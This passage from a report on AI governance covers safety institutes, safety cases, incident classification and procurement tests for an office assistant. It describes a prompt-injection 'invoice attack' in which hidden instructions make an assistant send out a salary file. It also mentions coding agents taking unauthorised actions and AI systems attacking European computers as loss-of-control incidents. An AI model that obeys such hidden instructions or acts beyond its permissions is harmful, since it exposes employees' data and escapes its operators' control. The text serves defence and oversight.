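The announcement did not assign work on bias to another body. British regulators already had powers over much of it: the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination, and Ofcom for illegal and harmful material online. They could enforce the law, but none had the institute's access to unreleased models.

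In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrated on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. Wired had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". No new federal body took over the fairness work. NIST kept its Risk Management Framework, and consumer protection and civil rights agencies kept their own powers.

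Politics entered the centre's work despite its narrower remit. When the centre tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that September, it measured how often they followed malicious instructions and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The second measure tests for factual error and political slant. Separate institutions can protect specialists' time and budgets, but the government in power still decides which harms they study.

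### One argument for one harm

A company can also separate risks by writing a safety case for each serious harm, without waiting for a new law or institute. A safety case has a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

For the office assistant described earlier, the claim might be that it can't permanently destroy the customer database. The argument would have two parts, each with its own evidence:

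- The assistant's account can't delete live records. The evidence is the list of permissions and a log of 50 attempted deletions that the database rejected.
- If someone grants that permission by mistake, the company can restore the data. The evidence is a drill in which staff rebuilt the database from a backup that the assistant couldn't reach.

A reader can challenge a specific step in the case, for instance by asking who checks the permissions after an update, which is much harder to do with a score of 87. It is also obvious when the case stops being valid, because any change to the permissions removes the evidence for the first part.

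Writing safety cases takes skilled people a lot of time, and a bad one can be worse than none. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the task as paperwork. Before relying on a safety case, a company should therefore have it reviewed by someone who wants to prove it wrong.

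### Sorting incidents three ways

Records of what went wrong need separating too. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, proposes in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board, that banks classify each incident or near miss by source, failure mode and consequence. By "failure mode" AIUC means the way control broke down, such as an unauthorised action, which is narrower than the sense used elsewhere here. Applied to four incidents already described, the scheme might look like this:

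| Incident | Source | Way control broke down | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse conversations in public logs | Configuration | Control failure | Data exposure |
| Coding agents' public screenshots | Tool that couldn't attach pictures | Unauthorised action | Data exposure |
| Invented references in the Deloitte report | Model and human oversight | Erroneous action | Financial loss |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Configuration | Control failure | No good match |

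A list with one column would put the first two incidents together as data leaks. The extra columns show that they need different repairs, since better web addresses wouldn't stop an agent from creating a public folder. The last row shows that AIUC designed the scheme for banks, which rarely worry about abuse of an ethnic group. AIUC also wants companies to record how they detected an incident and which control limited the damage. The main drawbacks are the staff time this takes and arguments about borderline cases. The records also become comparable only if many companies use the same categories.

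### Redrafting "the system shall be safe"

Ordinary buyers have the most control through their contracts, but many make little use of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 3.0% addressed cybersecurity and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability.

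The requirement "The system shall be safe" is almost impossible to enforce because it specifies neither the harms nor the acceptable level of risk. A company buying the office assistant could replace it with four requirements and a condition on severe harms. The numbers are only examples.

| Failure | Test every three months | Threshold | Responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 500 new questions from the staff handbook | At most 10 wrong and 50 unanswered | Application builder | Repair and retest within 10 working days; 10% off the fee until it passes |
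| Offensive content | 1,000 provoking prompts and 300 harmless ones that sound dangerous | At most 5 offensive replies and 15 refusals of harmless prompts | Application builder | New filter or model within 5 working days |
| Data leakage | 300 attempts to reach restricted files from ordinary accounts | None succeeds | Builder for enforcing access rights; buyer for setting them | Disconnect the files the same day; whoever caused the leak pays for notifying victims |
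| Unsafe action | 300 tasks on a copy of the company's systems | No action outside written limits; backup restored within 4 hours | Builder for the limits; buyer for the backup | Remove permission to change records the same day; whoever failed pays for recovery |
| Severe but rare harm | Review of the developer's own results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The developer has found each risk acceptable and published its reasons | Model developer, through the vendor | Notice within 72 hours if that judgement changes; buyer may leave without penalty |

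The first two rows limit refusals and missing answers as well as bad answers, so the vendor can't pass with an assistant that rarely answers. The next two rows have thresholds of zero because one failure can be very expensive. However, no leaks in 300 attempts shows only that the leak rate on such attempts is probably below 1%. The last row is a condition for keeping the contract. A vendor can't offset a failure there with good results elsewhere, and the buyer doesn't have to hire a biologist.

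Naming the company responsible for a risk isn't quite enough, because someone inside it has to manage that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The lesson for a smaller contract is that the person who owns a risk shouldn't also certify that it is under control.

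The four tests contain 2,400 items. At two minutes each, checking them takes 80 hours a quarter, or $16,000 a year at $50 an hour. That is 1.6% of a $1 million contract, which is about the median value in a collection of more than 600 state contracts cited by the Federation of American Scientists. For an assistant that costs $20,000 a year, it would be 80% of the price, which is far too much. Small buyers could share tests or keep only the two rows that matter most to them.

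### Failures between the categories

An assistant could pass every test in that contract and still be vulnerable to the invoice attack described earlier, in which hidden instructions make it send out the salary file. It passes the leakage test by refusing direct requests from staff. It also passes the action test, because it stays within its limits on ordinary tasks, and those limits allow it to send email. The attack works because the assistant follows a stranger's instructions while using the access of an employee who is entitled to the file.

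In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described this danger as a combination of three abilities: reading private data, reading material from strangers and sending information out. Each may be acceptable alone, so separate reviewers could approve all three. The contract therefore needs a fifth test, for example one that uses 200 emails and invoices containing hidden instructions. Any leak, false statement or forbidden action would count as a failure.

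Euro NCAP faced a similar problem when rating cars. Soft bonnets and automatic brakes both protect pedestrians and work better together, but they belong to different areas of the rating. A car must therefore earn at least 10 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists in an impact before it can earn any for braking automatically to avoid them. An AI buyer could likewise give an agent no credit for task performance until it resists hidden instructions.

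Separate tests can also hide tradeoffs, as critics say joint labels do. In the British experiments on political persuasion, methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their statements less accurate. A team that measured only persuasion would have missed this. To find such effects, someone has to run all the tests on the same version of a model and compare the results.

Even the four named risks in the EU code overlap. The open letter that Uuk summarises describes capable AI systems attacking European computer systems and calls these attacks loss-of-control incidents, so each was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. A security team would want to close the route the AI used, while a team working on control would want to know why it attacked. If the developer hasn't decided beforehand which team leads the response, each team may reasonably assume that the other has reported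 the incident.
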